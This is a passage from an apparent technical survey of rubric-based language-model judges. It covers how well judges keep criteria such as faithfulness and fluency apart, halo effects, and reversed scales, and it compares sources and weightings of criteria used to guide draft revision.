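Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checklist items one at a time to see which ones reduced agreement with people. In the checklists that had made agreement worse, about 40% of items were harmful in this sense. But when the researchers read 102 harmful items, they considered over 85% of them usable, and 77% of those overlapped with criteria that people had written for the same tasks. One item, which people might well write themselves, is whether a letter has about 250 words. Someone giving an overall grade may not count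 the words, or may forgive a letter that is slightly too long. A judge that counts them then agrees less with the grade, even though its verdict is correct and gives a reviser something definite to fix. Agreement with overall grades is therefore a poor way to decide which criteria a reviser should see.

### Scoring drafts or choosing between them

*JudgmentBench* (2026), a dataset of judgements by practising lawyers, provides the strongest case against rubrics as a measure of overall quality. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief, at three levels of quality. The prompt described six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness, and set them all to the same level, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". For each task, a lawyer either scored the three versions with a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better version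 in every pair. The researchers pooled the lawyers' results and checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

Lawyers recovered the correct order of three versions better by choosing between them than by scoring them with a rubric. The rank correlation with the correct order, averaged over the tasks, was 0.908 for choosing and 0.150 for scoring. This correlation is 1 if all three versions are in the right order, 0.5 if two neighbouring versions are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. Choosing was also faster, with a median time of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for scoring. When GPT-5.4 replaced the lawyers, its choices also recovered the order better than its rubric scores did.

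The two methods behind this striking gap differ in more than their use of criteria. Lawyers who chose between versions saw them side by side, while each version was scored separately with the rubric. No lawyer gave a single version an overall grade or compared two versions criterion by criterion, so we can't tell how much of the gap the rubric caused. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of comparison with their learned criteria, and accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 79.7% when the judge scored answers individually. Their judge was a language model working on general tasks, so the result may not apply to lawyers reading long documents.

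The way the researchers created the three versions also favours an overall choice. Because all six qualities rose and fell together, lawyers never had to weigh a precise but incomplete draft against a thorough but careless one. The prompts may also have produced differences in style that made the better version obvious. The rubrics came from an existing collection and award points for specific features of the work, so versions that differ in nuance or depth may sometimes deserve similar scores under them. The researchers acknowledge that rubrics might do better with drafts whose strengths and weaknesses are mixed, as is usual after a revision fixes one fault and causes another.

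They recommend choosing between outputs as the default for legal evaluations, and reserving rubrics for cases where someone, such as a reviser, needs to know what is wrong with the work.

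## Tests of whether judges tell criteria apart

A list of failed criteria helps a reviser only if each verdict depends only on its own criterion. Suppose a summary of the Ebola article reads, "In 2019 it was by the FDA that the first Ebola vaccine its approval received." The sentence is clumsy but true. If the clumsiness lowers the judge's faithfulness rating, the reviser will check the year, find nothing wrong and perhaps delete the sentence to be safe, losing a key fact. Given only an overall score of 3 out of 5, the reviser would at least not have gone looking for a false claim.

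A judge that confuses faithfulness with fluency may still give the right overall grade, so the confusion can't be found by checking agreement on overall grades. Researchers have therefore designed tests that examine the individual criteria.

### Damaging one quality on purpose

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) first had GPT-3.5 score news summaries from SummEval, a collection that experts had already rated on four criteria. The model's scores for one criterion sometimes correlated better with the experts' ratings on a different criterion than with their ratings on the same one. Its scores for the four criteria also correlated with each other much more strongly than the experts' did. GPT-3.5 brought up other qualities when explaining its fluency scores.

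Vague definitions could cause the same confusion in people, so Hu and colleagues read about 300 papers and wrote clear definitions of 11 common criteria. Some criteria include others; fluency, for example, includes grammaticality. They also devised 18 ways of damaging a text, each aimed at one quality. GPT-4 produced the damaged versions from hand-written examples, and human annotators checked the method. One original text summarizes a chat in which Josh wants to buy a tablet, Brian recommends brands other than Apple, and Josh plans to call Brian after work.

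| Damage | Effect on the summary | Scores that should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | "Josh wantts to buy a tablet" | Grammaticality and fluency |
| Sentence exchange | The planned call comes first and the wish for a tablet last | Coherence |
| Sentence deletion | The planned call is missing | Informativeness |
| Negation | Josh will not call Brian | Non-contradiction |

For each kind of damage and each criterion, they calculated

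drop = average of (score of the original − score of the damaged version)

Scores should clearly drop for the damaged quality and for any broader criterion that includes it, and stay the same for all other criteria. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, and concluded that language model judges, including GPT-4, confuse criteria.

When a tester makes a change that should affect only one criterion, a drop in another criterion's score is direct evidence that the judge confuses the two. Such changes are hard to make. For example, a wrong year in an Ebola summary should lower the scores for both faithfulness and completeness. The tester has to work out such side effects beforehand, or the test will count correct scores as errors.

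### Whether the overall grade follows from the criteria

Many judges rate several criteria and also give an overall grade. Schematic adherence is the share of the variation in the overall grades that the judge's own criterion scores explain. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, calculate it with a regression that includes interactions between criteria. For faithfulness F and completeness C, a regression of this kind could be

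overall = b₀ + b₁F + b₂C + b₃F² + b₄C² + b₅FC + error

The last product allows completeness to count for less when a summary is unfaithful. Schematic adherence is then the regression's R²:

R² = 1 − (variance of the errors / variance of the overall grades)

Feuer and colleagues convert R² into a measure of unexplained judgement, √(1 − R²), so an R² of 0.75 gives 0.5. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, this measure tended to be much larger than the judges' sensitivity to formatting. They attribute this mostly to the benchmark's design and less to any particular judge's failings.

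If R² is low, a reviser could fix every listed fault without improving the overall grade. But a high R² doesn't show that the judge tells criteria apart, because a judge that picks an overall grade and copies it to every criterion has an R² of 1.

Factor analysis can test for this copying by identifying a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many scores. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied it to 12,000 GPT-4o judgements on the same benchmark, covering correctness, safety, completeness, conciseness and style. Correctness, completeness and style depended strongly on the same factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The published loadings imply correlations of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 between these three criteria. Conciseness depended mainly on a different factor, and safety on none of them.

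If a reviser gets low marks for correctness, completeness and style from such a judge, it learns little more than it would from one mark. The marks may still be fair, because strong models tend to do well on all three criteria and weak ones badly.

A more direct test is to change the criteria and see whether the overall verdict changes. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. Rerunning the judge with the same instructions changed the result (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts. Switching to instructions that put accuracy first changed it on 26.9%, which is 6.7 points above the average for rerunning each set of instructions unchanged. The overall score changed by only half a point out of 100, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

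The criteria had a small effect on the verdicts. Asking for the verdict alone, without any reasoning first, changed the result on 41.6% of prompts. But the accuracy instructions also omitted the step in which the judge writes its own answer first, and the verdict-only format also omitted the instruction to look for errors.

### Why correlated scores do not prove a halo effect

Essays with sound arguments often have good grammar too, because good writers tend to do both well. Even a perfectly fair judge's scores for argument and grammar will therefore be correlated. There is a halo effect only if the scores are more strongly correlated than the qualities themselves.

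Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, investigated this in an audit whose hypotheses and decision rules were settled before data collection. Twelve models each scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school examination, on its five official criteria. A statistical model from educational measurement then predicted every score. It treats the chance of a score at level k, compared with the level below, as a matter of four quantities:

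log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = essay quality − judge severity − criterion difficulty − threshold for level k

Another term accounts for differences between repeated runs. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. If the model predicts a 3 for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives a 4 for both, the residuals are +1 and +1. Residual halo is the average correlation between the residuals for different criteria. A strong essay has high predicted scores on everything, so its strength alone doesn't produce large residuals.

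The judges' raw correlations between criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, similar to the range of 0.54 to 0.74 for trained human raters of English essays. After subtracting the predictions, Sunkavalli first compared the judges' residual halo on the Brazilian essays with the human raters' residual halo on two sets of English essays. The judges appeared to have at least as much halo as the human raters. But this comparison mixed two languages and two scoring schemes, so Sunkavalli had eleven of the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and recalculated their residual halo.

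| Residual halo | Judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and criteria | 0.26 on average (0.15 to 0.49) | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
| Same essays and traits, set 7 | median 0.19 (0.07 to 0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays and traits, set 8 | median 0.37 (0.27 to 0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The second comparison reversed the first result. No judge had more halo than the worse of the two human raters on either set, and only two judges on set 8 had more than the better one. Sunkavalli still considers the question unresolved because the second comparison wasn't in the original plan and was made only after the first result was known.

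Some of the reversal may also come from the judges agreeing with each other. The same human raters had a residual halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only people, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges. With eleven judges and two people in the model, the judges largely determine its estimate of an essay's quality. A person who likes an essay more than the judges do will then score it higher than predicted on every trait, which counts as halo.

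The audit's test of a remedy doesn't depend on comparison with people. In the main experiment, the judge scored all five criteria in one call. When six of the cheaper models scored each criterion in a separate call, residual halo fell for five of them, and the median across the six fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Separate calls can therefore make the scores more distinct, although RAND found that judging criteria separately often reduces agreement with overall grades.

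### Different criteria, different groupings

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, returned to SummEval with two newer open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. Each judge scored 1,600 summaries on four criteria, with a separate prompt for each:

- Coherence: the sentences build on one another.
- Consistency: the summary is true to the article, as with faithfulness in the Ebola examples.
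- Fluency: the individual sentences are well formed.
- Relevance: the summary selects the important content and leaves out the rest.

Three experts and five crowd workers had rated the same summaries. Haldar and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely each group's scores on one criterion matched its scores on another. Alpha is 1 for identical scores, 0 for chance agreement and negative for systematic disagreement. An evaluator who always gives a summary the same score on every criterion would have an alpha of 1 for every pair of criteria.

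| | Average alpha between criteria | Criteria with similar scores |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 | Coherence with relevance (0.52), consistency with fluency (0.43) |
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | Every pair (0.36 to 0.57) |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | Most of all coherence with fluency (0.53) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | Coherence, fluency and relevance, weakly (0.23 to 0.28) |

Both judges separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts and far more sharply than the crowd workers, but they grouped them differently. The pair Gemma 3 scored most similarly, coherence and fluency, had an alpha of −0.17 among the experts. When Gemma 3 gives a summary low marks for both, poor organisation may also have lowered the fluency score, or awkward sentences may have lowered the coherence score. A reviser could therefore polish the sentences of a summary that needs reorganising.

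Alpha may also overstate how well the judges separate the criteria, because it depends on the level of the scores as well as on which summaries score higher. A judge that gave every summary a 5 for consistency and a 3 for fluency would have an alpha close to −1 for the pair, even though it hadn't distinguished any summary from another. Both judges gave high scores for consistency and much lower ones for fluency. The crowd workers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, which raises their alpha.

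The judges' fluency scores also rarely matched the experts'. The experts' median rating was a perfect 5 for 86% of the summaries, but Gemma 3 matched their rating on only 13% and Qwen 3.5 on 25%. One likely reason is that the SummEval summaries are entirely in lower case, and the fluency criterion mentions capitalisation errors. The experts evidently did not mark this down, while the judges may have applied the wording literally. If so, a revision loop that always works on the lowest-scoring criterion would correct capital letters even when the summary contains a false claim.

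Haldar and colleagues found that a simple predictor trained on the judges' internal states agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did in seven of eight cases. They broke the internal states down into thousands of features and, for each criterion, trained the predictor on a few dozen that tracked the experts' ratings. For fluency, agreement with the experts rose from −0.42 to 0.56 when Gemma 3 was the judge and from −0.11 to 0.60 when Qwen 3.5 was.

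Features for different criteria also overlapped less than features for the same criterion found in two separate samples. This shows that the models' internal states contain information that distinguishes the criteria, but not that the judges use it when they score. Unlike the judges, the predictors had learned from expert ratings. Haldar and colleagues recommend the method for diagnosing a judge, but it requires access to the model's internals.

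### Renumbering the levels

When a judge rates several criteria from 1 to 5, a reviser may compare the numbers to decide what to fix first. This assumes that each number stands for its description in the rubric. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this assumption by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, while keeping the descriptions unchanged. They then subtracted the new scores from 6 to convert them back to the original scale. If a judge follows the descriptions, the converted scores should match the original ones.

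Judges also change their minds when nothing has changed, so Kim and colleagues ran the original rubric twice and calculated

deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time but matched them only 80.8% of the time after the reversal, a deficit of 16.9 points. GPT-5.4 matched its scores about as often after the reversal (81.9%), but its deficit was only 4.2 points because it repeated its own scores only 86.2% of the time. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the deficit was positive in 34 of 35 cases and exceeded 2 points in 30.

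The reversal affected some criteria more than others. Six of the seven judges had their smallest SummEval deficit on consistency and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges are steadier when they can check a text against a source than when they have to form a general impression, but there are exceptions. GPT-5.4 was least steady on consistency, and on another benchmark safety was among the most affected qualities, even though the criteria for safety were fairly explicit.

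A scale on which 1 is best is unusual, so judges' mistakes on it don't prove that ordinary scores are equally wrong. Averaging the normal and reversed scores brought judges slightly closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, but required scoring each output twice. For a reviser, the result is mainly a reason not to assume that coherence is a worse problem than faithfulness because it scored 3 and faithfulness scored 4. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid such comparisons, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether reversing the yes and no labels would affect the verdicts.

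### Separate calls and shared mistakes

Separate calls reduce halo, but they don't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive language models judge outputs from seven benchmarks, both with one criterion per call and with the whole rubric in one call. The whole-rubric call still produced a verdict on every criterion, unlike RAND's simplest method, which produced a single grade. They compared the results with human labels and with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation.

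The main conclusions were the same whether the judges were given one criterion per call or the whole rubric. On all seven collections with graded levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch also looked at the errors that one decision model, Jev, made most confidently, and found that the language models had given the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time with one criterion per call and 96.8% with the whole rubric. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%.

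Asking a second model to confirm a verdict therefore helps a revision loop less than one might hope, because if one judge marks a summary as unfaithful for its clumsy prose, another may well do the same. The whole-rubric method was cheaper. With GPT-5.6 Luna it cost 16 times as much as Jev instead of 29 times, and with Gemini 3.8 Flash it cost 182 times as much instead of 325 times. The saving is especially useful in training, where a system may judge huge numbers of outputs.

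### Reliability statistics that reward a halo

Some researchers assess judges with internal-consistency statistics from educational testing, such as Cronbach's alpha and its yes-or-no version, KR-20. These rise when the items on a test rise and fall together. For K items with an average correlation of ρ, a standard form is

reliability = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With ten items, standardized Cronbach's alpha is 0.53 when the average correlation between items is 0.1, and 0.91 when it is 0.5. A high alpha is good in a test of one ability, but it is ambiguous for a judge that is supposed to separate criteria, because a halo effect raises the correlations and makes the judge look more reliable.

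In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every item was known. The judge got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20, a reliability coefficient, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have had almost the same low value, which would normally suggest that a judge is unreliable.

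KR-20 depended mostly on how much the answers varied in quality. In simulations that held the judge's error rate constant, it ranged from 0.01 when all answers were of similar quality to 0.68 when quality varied widely. The judge's actual mistakes also raised KR-20 because they clustered within particular questions and answers. If the judge had made the same number of mistakes at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47.

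Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects each checklist item, which requires correct labels. This judge accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. These figures are much more useful for a revision loop than a reliability of 0.52, because they show which items need rewording and that the judge tends to err by accepting items that are missing.

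Repeating a judgement is a similarly limited check. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 judges, found two that gave almost the same results when rerun but were strongly influenced by the order in which they saw two answers. A judge that confuses clumsy writing with false claims could be just as consistent.

### Older and newer judges

Hu and colleagues (2024) and Haldar and colleagues (2026) both tested judges on SummEval's four criteria, asking about one criterion at a time. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 confused the criteria, with scores that were far more correlated across criteria than the experts' were. Haldar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept the criteria separate. This suggests that judges have improved, but some of the apparent progress could come from the change of statistic. Hu and colleagues used ordinary correlation, which ignores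 whether one criterion's scores are consistently higher than another's, while Haldar and colleagues used a statistic that counts such differences as separation.

The essay audit also shows that a newer model doesn't always separate criteria better. On the Brazilian essays, residual halo fell from 0.38 with Llama 3.3 to 0.16 with Llama 4 Maverick, but it rose from 0.25 with Amazon's Nova Lite to 0.49 with Nova 2 Lite. Developers who update their judge would need to check it again.

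The newer studies give good reason to doubt that current judges reduce every rubric to one overall impression. They don't show that a low score on a criterion reflects a flaw in that quality, because none of them deliberately worsened one quality and checked whether the scores for the others changed. Confusing two criteria can also harm a revision more than a mild halo effect across all of them. If a halo lowers every score by a similar amount, the weakest criterion still has the lowest score, but a judge that mistakes clumsy writing for false claims leads the reviser to work on the wrong problem.

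Developers can run the 2024 test on their own judge at little expense. For example, they could take fifty accurate, well-written news summaries and make two altered copies of each, one with a wrong date and one with scrambled word order. The faithfulness score should fall for the copies with wrong dates and stay the same for the scrambled copies, as long as their meaning is still clear.

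## Studies of where criteria come from

A judge can only report faults that its criteria cover. If no criterion covers completeness, a summary of the Ebola article that omits COVID-19 can pass every check, and the reviser isn't told about the omission. Developers get criteria from several sources, which differ in cost and in what they tend to miss.

### Criteria that people write

Using one fixed list of criteria for a whole task takes the least effort. SummEval uses the same four criteria, including coherence, for every news summary. A fixed list makes summaries of different articles comparable, but it can't include items that apply to only one article, such as "dates the approval to 2019", so the judge has to work out what each summary should say.

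Experts can instead write criteria for each question. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The earlier criterion about going to the hospital if unconscious is typical.

This work takes a lot of time. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) estimate that each of the 820 reasoning problems in *GIM*, a benchmark from Meta, took about 11 person-hours, including the reference answer, the criteria and the reviews. One problem presents a letter dated 1955 and asks where and when the meeting it mentions took place. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, but the US only introduced ZIP codes in 1963, so the letter is probably a forgery. The first criterion, "Notes that ZIP codes did not exist in 1955," would be unlikely to appear in a general list of good qualities.

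### Criteria from choices and comments

Criteria can also come from judgements that people have already made. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show a language model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and have it write criteria that explain the preference. These include "hard rules", which restate explicit requirements in the prompt, and "principles", such as sound reasoning. The model then judges the same pair using its rubric, and Liu and colleagues discard the rubric if the rejected answer wins.

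Suppose people preferred Summary B of the Ebola article, which is padded but accurate, to Summary A, which has the wrong year. From this comparison, the model might write the criterion "Gives the correct date for each event". But the comparison would give it no reason to require the statement that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely that year, because both summaries include it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) derives criteria from the task alone, partly to include requirements on which the answers don't differ. A reviser needs these too, because the next draft may drop a fact that both earlier answers contained.

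*QUBRIC* (2026) partly addresses this problem by prompting the model to treat content that appears in both answers as probably essential. This would recover the COVID-19 requirement, but it could also turn a shared mistake into a requirement.

The filter in *OpenRubrics* checks only whether the rubric as a whole picks the right answer. A rubric with one decisive criterion and four useless ones can pass, and a reviser would then try to satisfy all five.

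Comments in the margin of a draft record reasons as well as choices. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, have a language model turn a collection of such comments into criteria with at least four parts. If an editor had written "2014 was the outbreak" beside the false date in Summary A, the criterion might look like this (the example is invented):

- When it applies: a sentence gives the date of an event.
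- What to say: the date belongs to a different event in the article, and the comment should name both events.
- Boundary: a missing date is a matter of completeness.
- Example: the sentence that dates the approval to 2014, with the editor's comment.

A model then uses the rubric to predict the expert's comments on marked passages and names the criteria behind each prediction. A judge scores each prediction from 0 to 10 on how well it matches the real comment. Where predictions fail, another model adds, splits, rewrites or merges criteria.

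Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 after refinement. However, seven of the tasks used comments the researchers had constructed from existing criteria, so a rubric already existed to be recovered. On the two tasks with naturally collected comments, the scores rose only from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. The test also supplied the passages that the expert had marked, so it doesn't show whether a judge using the rubric would find them. Yoshida and colleagues did find that refined rubrics guided revisions better than the first rubric or no rubric.

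### Criteria from the request alone

Many systems have no experts, preferences or comments to draw on, so a language model writes the criteria from the user's request. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared such criteria with the physicians' criteria in HealthBench. The generated criteria captured some of the general intent but missed much of the clinical detail. Showing the models human-written rubrics helped modestly when the rubrics were chosen at random, and more when they were for similar questions.

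For Writer-R1, Zhao and colleagues divide the work into three steps, each meant to prevent a different fault:

1. The model proposes 15 to 20 criteria, explaining for each what it assesses, why it matters and how to observe it. At least half must be specific to the request. Starting with a long list guards against omission.
2. The model merges and selects these to leave 5 to 8. This guards against double counting. If a rubric contained both "correct dates" and "factual accuracy", a false year would lower the score twice.
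3. For each remaining criterion, the model describes 5 to 8 performance levels, each worth two consecutive scores (1–2, 3–4 and so on). This guards against vagueness. For the quality of an argument, the levels might depend on whether the evidence is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion and whether the text explains the connection.

The third step also affects the weights. The overall score is the total points earned divided by the total maximum points. A criterion with five levels has a maximum of 10 and one with eight levels has a maximum of 16, so the second counts 1.6 times as much just because the model described more levels.

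To test the three-step procedure, Zhao and colleagues trained one small writer with rubrics it produced and another with rubrics that the same model wrote in a single call. The first scored 0.816 on WritingBench and the second 0.719, slightly below the 0.725 of a writer trained without rubrics. The rubrics also determined which example texts each writer learned from and guided its writing during the test, so the result supports the procedure as a whole but doesn't show which step matters.

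### Which source leads to better revisions

Zhao and colleagues also compared sources of criteria, using the revision loop that had outperformed overall feedback. Each writer revised its drafts with criteria from one source at a time, and the WritingBench critic graded the results. They trained RubricGen-4B, a small model, on 19,000 requests paired with three-step rubrics.

| Source of criteria | Writer: DeepSeek-V3 | Writer: DeepSeek-V3.1 | Writer: DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
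|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 0.745 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| Human-curated | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.838 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.788 | 0.846 | 0.836 |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.809 | 0.845 | 0.843 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.849 |
| RubricGen-4B | 0.803 | 0.846 | 0.864 |

RubricGen-4B's criteria worked best for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, but for DeepSeek-V3 they only matched the human-curated ones. The human-curated criteria worked best for LongCat-Flash-Chat. DeepSeek-R1's criteria were the weakest for two of the three writers and beat the human-curated ones for the third. A developer therefore can't choose the best source of criteria for one writer by testing another.

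Where the criteria came from mattered somewhat less than having criteria at all. Even criteria from the worst source raised the score by 0.029 to 0.043 over the first draft, while the best and worst sources differed by 0.021 to 0.031.

WritingBench generates its own grading criteria for each request, and these may resemble machine-written criteria more closely than human-curated ones. The results therefore don't establish that a small model's criteria describe good writing better than people's do. RubricGen-4B also didn't lead on every requirement. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, revisions based on its criteria scored 0.820 on length, compared with 0.840 for those based on human-curated criteria.

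### Models applying their own criteria

A model that writes sensible criteria may still apply them inconsistently. In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote criteria for four tasks and scored outputs with them. Each model scored the outputs once with the criteria alone and once with scored examples added. If a model interprets its criteria consistently, the examples should change few of its scores. The models also did this with criteria written by people. The table shows the share of scores that stayed the same, averaged over the five models.

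| Task | Model's own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 76% | 85% |
| Following instructions | 75% | 78% |
| News summaries | 63% | 60% |
| Biomedical summaries | 64% | 60% |

The models were not generally more consistent when they wrote the criteria themselves. With both kinds of criteria, scores were less consistent for summaries, where the judge has to check content against a source. The biomedical average also combines very different results, since GPT-4o kept 92% of its scores and GPT-4o mini only 41%. Despite this agreement, GPT-4o's two sets of scores had a correlation of just 0.53, which can happen when most outputs get the same score.

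The models' agreement with people followed a similar pattern. When the models used human criteria, Siro and colleagues report correlations with human scores of about 0.8 to 0.9 for conversation and instructions, around 0.5 for news summaries and below 0.3 for biomedical summaries. The models judged clarity and engagement well but factual accuracy poorly. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but a revision loop for factual text still needs to check that the criteria lead to correct verdicts.

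### Criteria from several roles

Criteria generated from a single prompt can also share a blind spot. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to analyse the strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A rubric generated from one prompt includes the criterion "Lists all NASDAQ-listed companies". No readable answer could do this, and a reviser following the criterion would keep adding companies.

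The method prompts the model separately as a user, an expert in the subject, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist, then pools the resulting criteria. For the NASDAQ request, the pooled rubric gives credit to an answer that states that full coverage is impractical and sets a narrower scope.

Fu and colleagues tested the rubrics by using them to pick the better answer. With the small model Qwen2.5-3B, rubrics written from the five roles scored 51.2% on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 43.9% when the model wrote criteria five times without roles. On JudgeBench, which uses pairs of answers, the scores were 55.1% and 45.1%. Using different perspectives therefore seems to help more than repetition alone.

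An accuracy of 45.1% on pairs is below chance, probably because ties count as errors. A longer and more varied rubric produces fewer ties, which may explain part of the gain.

When Fu and colleagues had a model merge similar criteria and remove conflicting ones, accuracy on JudgeBench fell by 8 to 15 points, which seems to contradict Writer-R1's second step. They argue that merging removes useful differences between roles. Ties may also explain the drop, because merging leaves fewer yes-or-no items to separate two answers, but this matters less for a reviser. Neither study tested the effect of merging alone on revision.

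### What makes a good criterion

Chen and colleagues define rubrics by four properties: the criteria are explicit, organised, separable into independent units, and possible to verify. Patel and colleagues turn similar ideals into rules for their experts, with examples:

| Rule | Weak criterion | Better criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | "Calculates the length of side AB." | "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters." |
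| Clear | "The response is clearly formatted to be easy to read." | "Uses a bullet-point list." |
| Atomic (one requirement each) | Names Ares as the god of war and gives his parents | Two criteria, one for the name and one for the parents |
| No overlap | "Bob is the victim" and "Larry killed Bob" | "Bob is the victim" and "Larry was the killer" |

A judge can check the better versions more easily, but they aren't always better guides for a reviser. The self-contained version gives away the answer, as the checklists in *RefineBench* could. The bullet-point rule replaces readability with one way of achieving it, so a reviser might break up a readable paragraph. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* tries to avoid this by keeping only criteria that substantially different good answers could meet. *QUBRIC*, by contrast, forbids abstract criteria that depend on the judge's own knowledge.

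Some qualities are hard to split into atomic criteria. In another of Patel and colleagues' problems, a doctoral student wants to write a letter explaining a difficulty in polymer chemistry to a friend who was offered a place on a similar doctorate but became a coal miner. A good letter treats the friend as a fellow chemist. The rubric has two criteria: the letter avoids scientific basics or unnecessary detail, and it avoids needless comparisons with mining. The first criterion contains two requirements and relies on the judge's sense of what is unnecessary. A letter that never mentioned the chemistry could pass both criteria. They cover common ways to get the tone wrong but don't describe the right tone.

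Coherence raises a similar difficulty. A judge can check that each sentence follows from the one before and still miss that the text wanders from its subject. Siro and colleagues found that models' coherence scores were close to people's for conversation, where coherence mainly depends on whether a reply fits what came before. The scores differed more for summaries, where coherence depends on the structure of the whole text. For qualities like this, a comment on the whole draft may help a reviser more than a list of small checks.

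Clear wording also improves agreement less than one might expect. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts that physicians gave on 34 criteria shared across many conversations. Physicians judging the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between criteria explained less than 7% of the variation in disagreement. Criteria that called for value judgements caused somewhat more disagreement, but a model that combined this factor with the lengths of the criterion and the answer explained only about 1% of the variation.

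Problems in the conversation itself mattered more. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but this too explained only a small part of it. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute most of the variation to the particular case. Two physicians would therefore often still disagree about the same answer after a criterion was rewritten.

Criteria can be independent in the sense that they assess different things, or in the sense that failing one doesn't make failing another more likely. The three criteria in the forged letter's rubric are independent only in the first sense. They require the answer to note the problem with the ZIP code, call the letter probably inauthentic, and say that a historian can't rely on the meeting having happened. A model that misses the ZIP code problem will probably fail all three, and a reviser can fix all three by correcting that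 one oversight. Zhao and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and try only to stop several criteria from assessing the same thing.

### Who sets the weights

Overlapping criteria give unintended extra weight to what they have in common. If three of ten equally weighted items check the date of the Ebola approval, the date determines 30% of the score. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example about longer hours in which an answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks scores lower than a less informative one, because the less informative answer's recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

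Fu and colleagues keep such overlaps on purpose, reasoning that a concern is probably important if several roles raise it. This can make sense for ranking, but a reviser that counts failed items to decide what to fix first would treat one false date as three problems.

Weighting criteria equally is also a choice, since several criteria about style can together outweigh one about factual correctness. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) used 16 equally weighted criteria. Changing the weights reversed the order of two language models, but all four models still outscored the students.

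Someone can instead assign the weights deliberately. *GAPS* (2025), a medical benchmark, criticizes HealthBench for giving no transparent reason for ranking one item above another, and derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines. This makes the reasons easier to inspect, but it leaves many of the decisions to the people who wrote the guidelines. In the multi-role method, the language model sets the weights itself, giving 3 to a core need, 2 to a significant issue and 1 to polish.

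Some weights reflect how easy a criterion is to judge instead of how much it matters. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) criticises equal weighting because judges assess tone less reliably than length. Patel and colleagues multiply each criterion's score by the judge's confidence, so a pass with a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.6 points. This limits the influence of uncertain verdicts, but an excellent tone may score lower than a correct word count.

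A reward model's learned score includes an implicit weight for each criterion. These weights depend on who made the choices used to train the model and which trade-offs those people happened to see. A patient or physician who thinks safety should count for more has no explicit weight to dispute.

Sun and colleagues found on RubricBench that learned weights can predict people's choices better than equal weights. Their method learns the weights from preferences but names the criteria, so people can still inspect and dispute the result.

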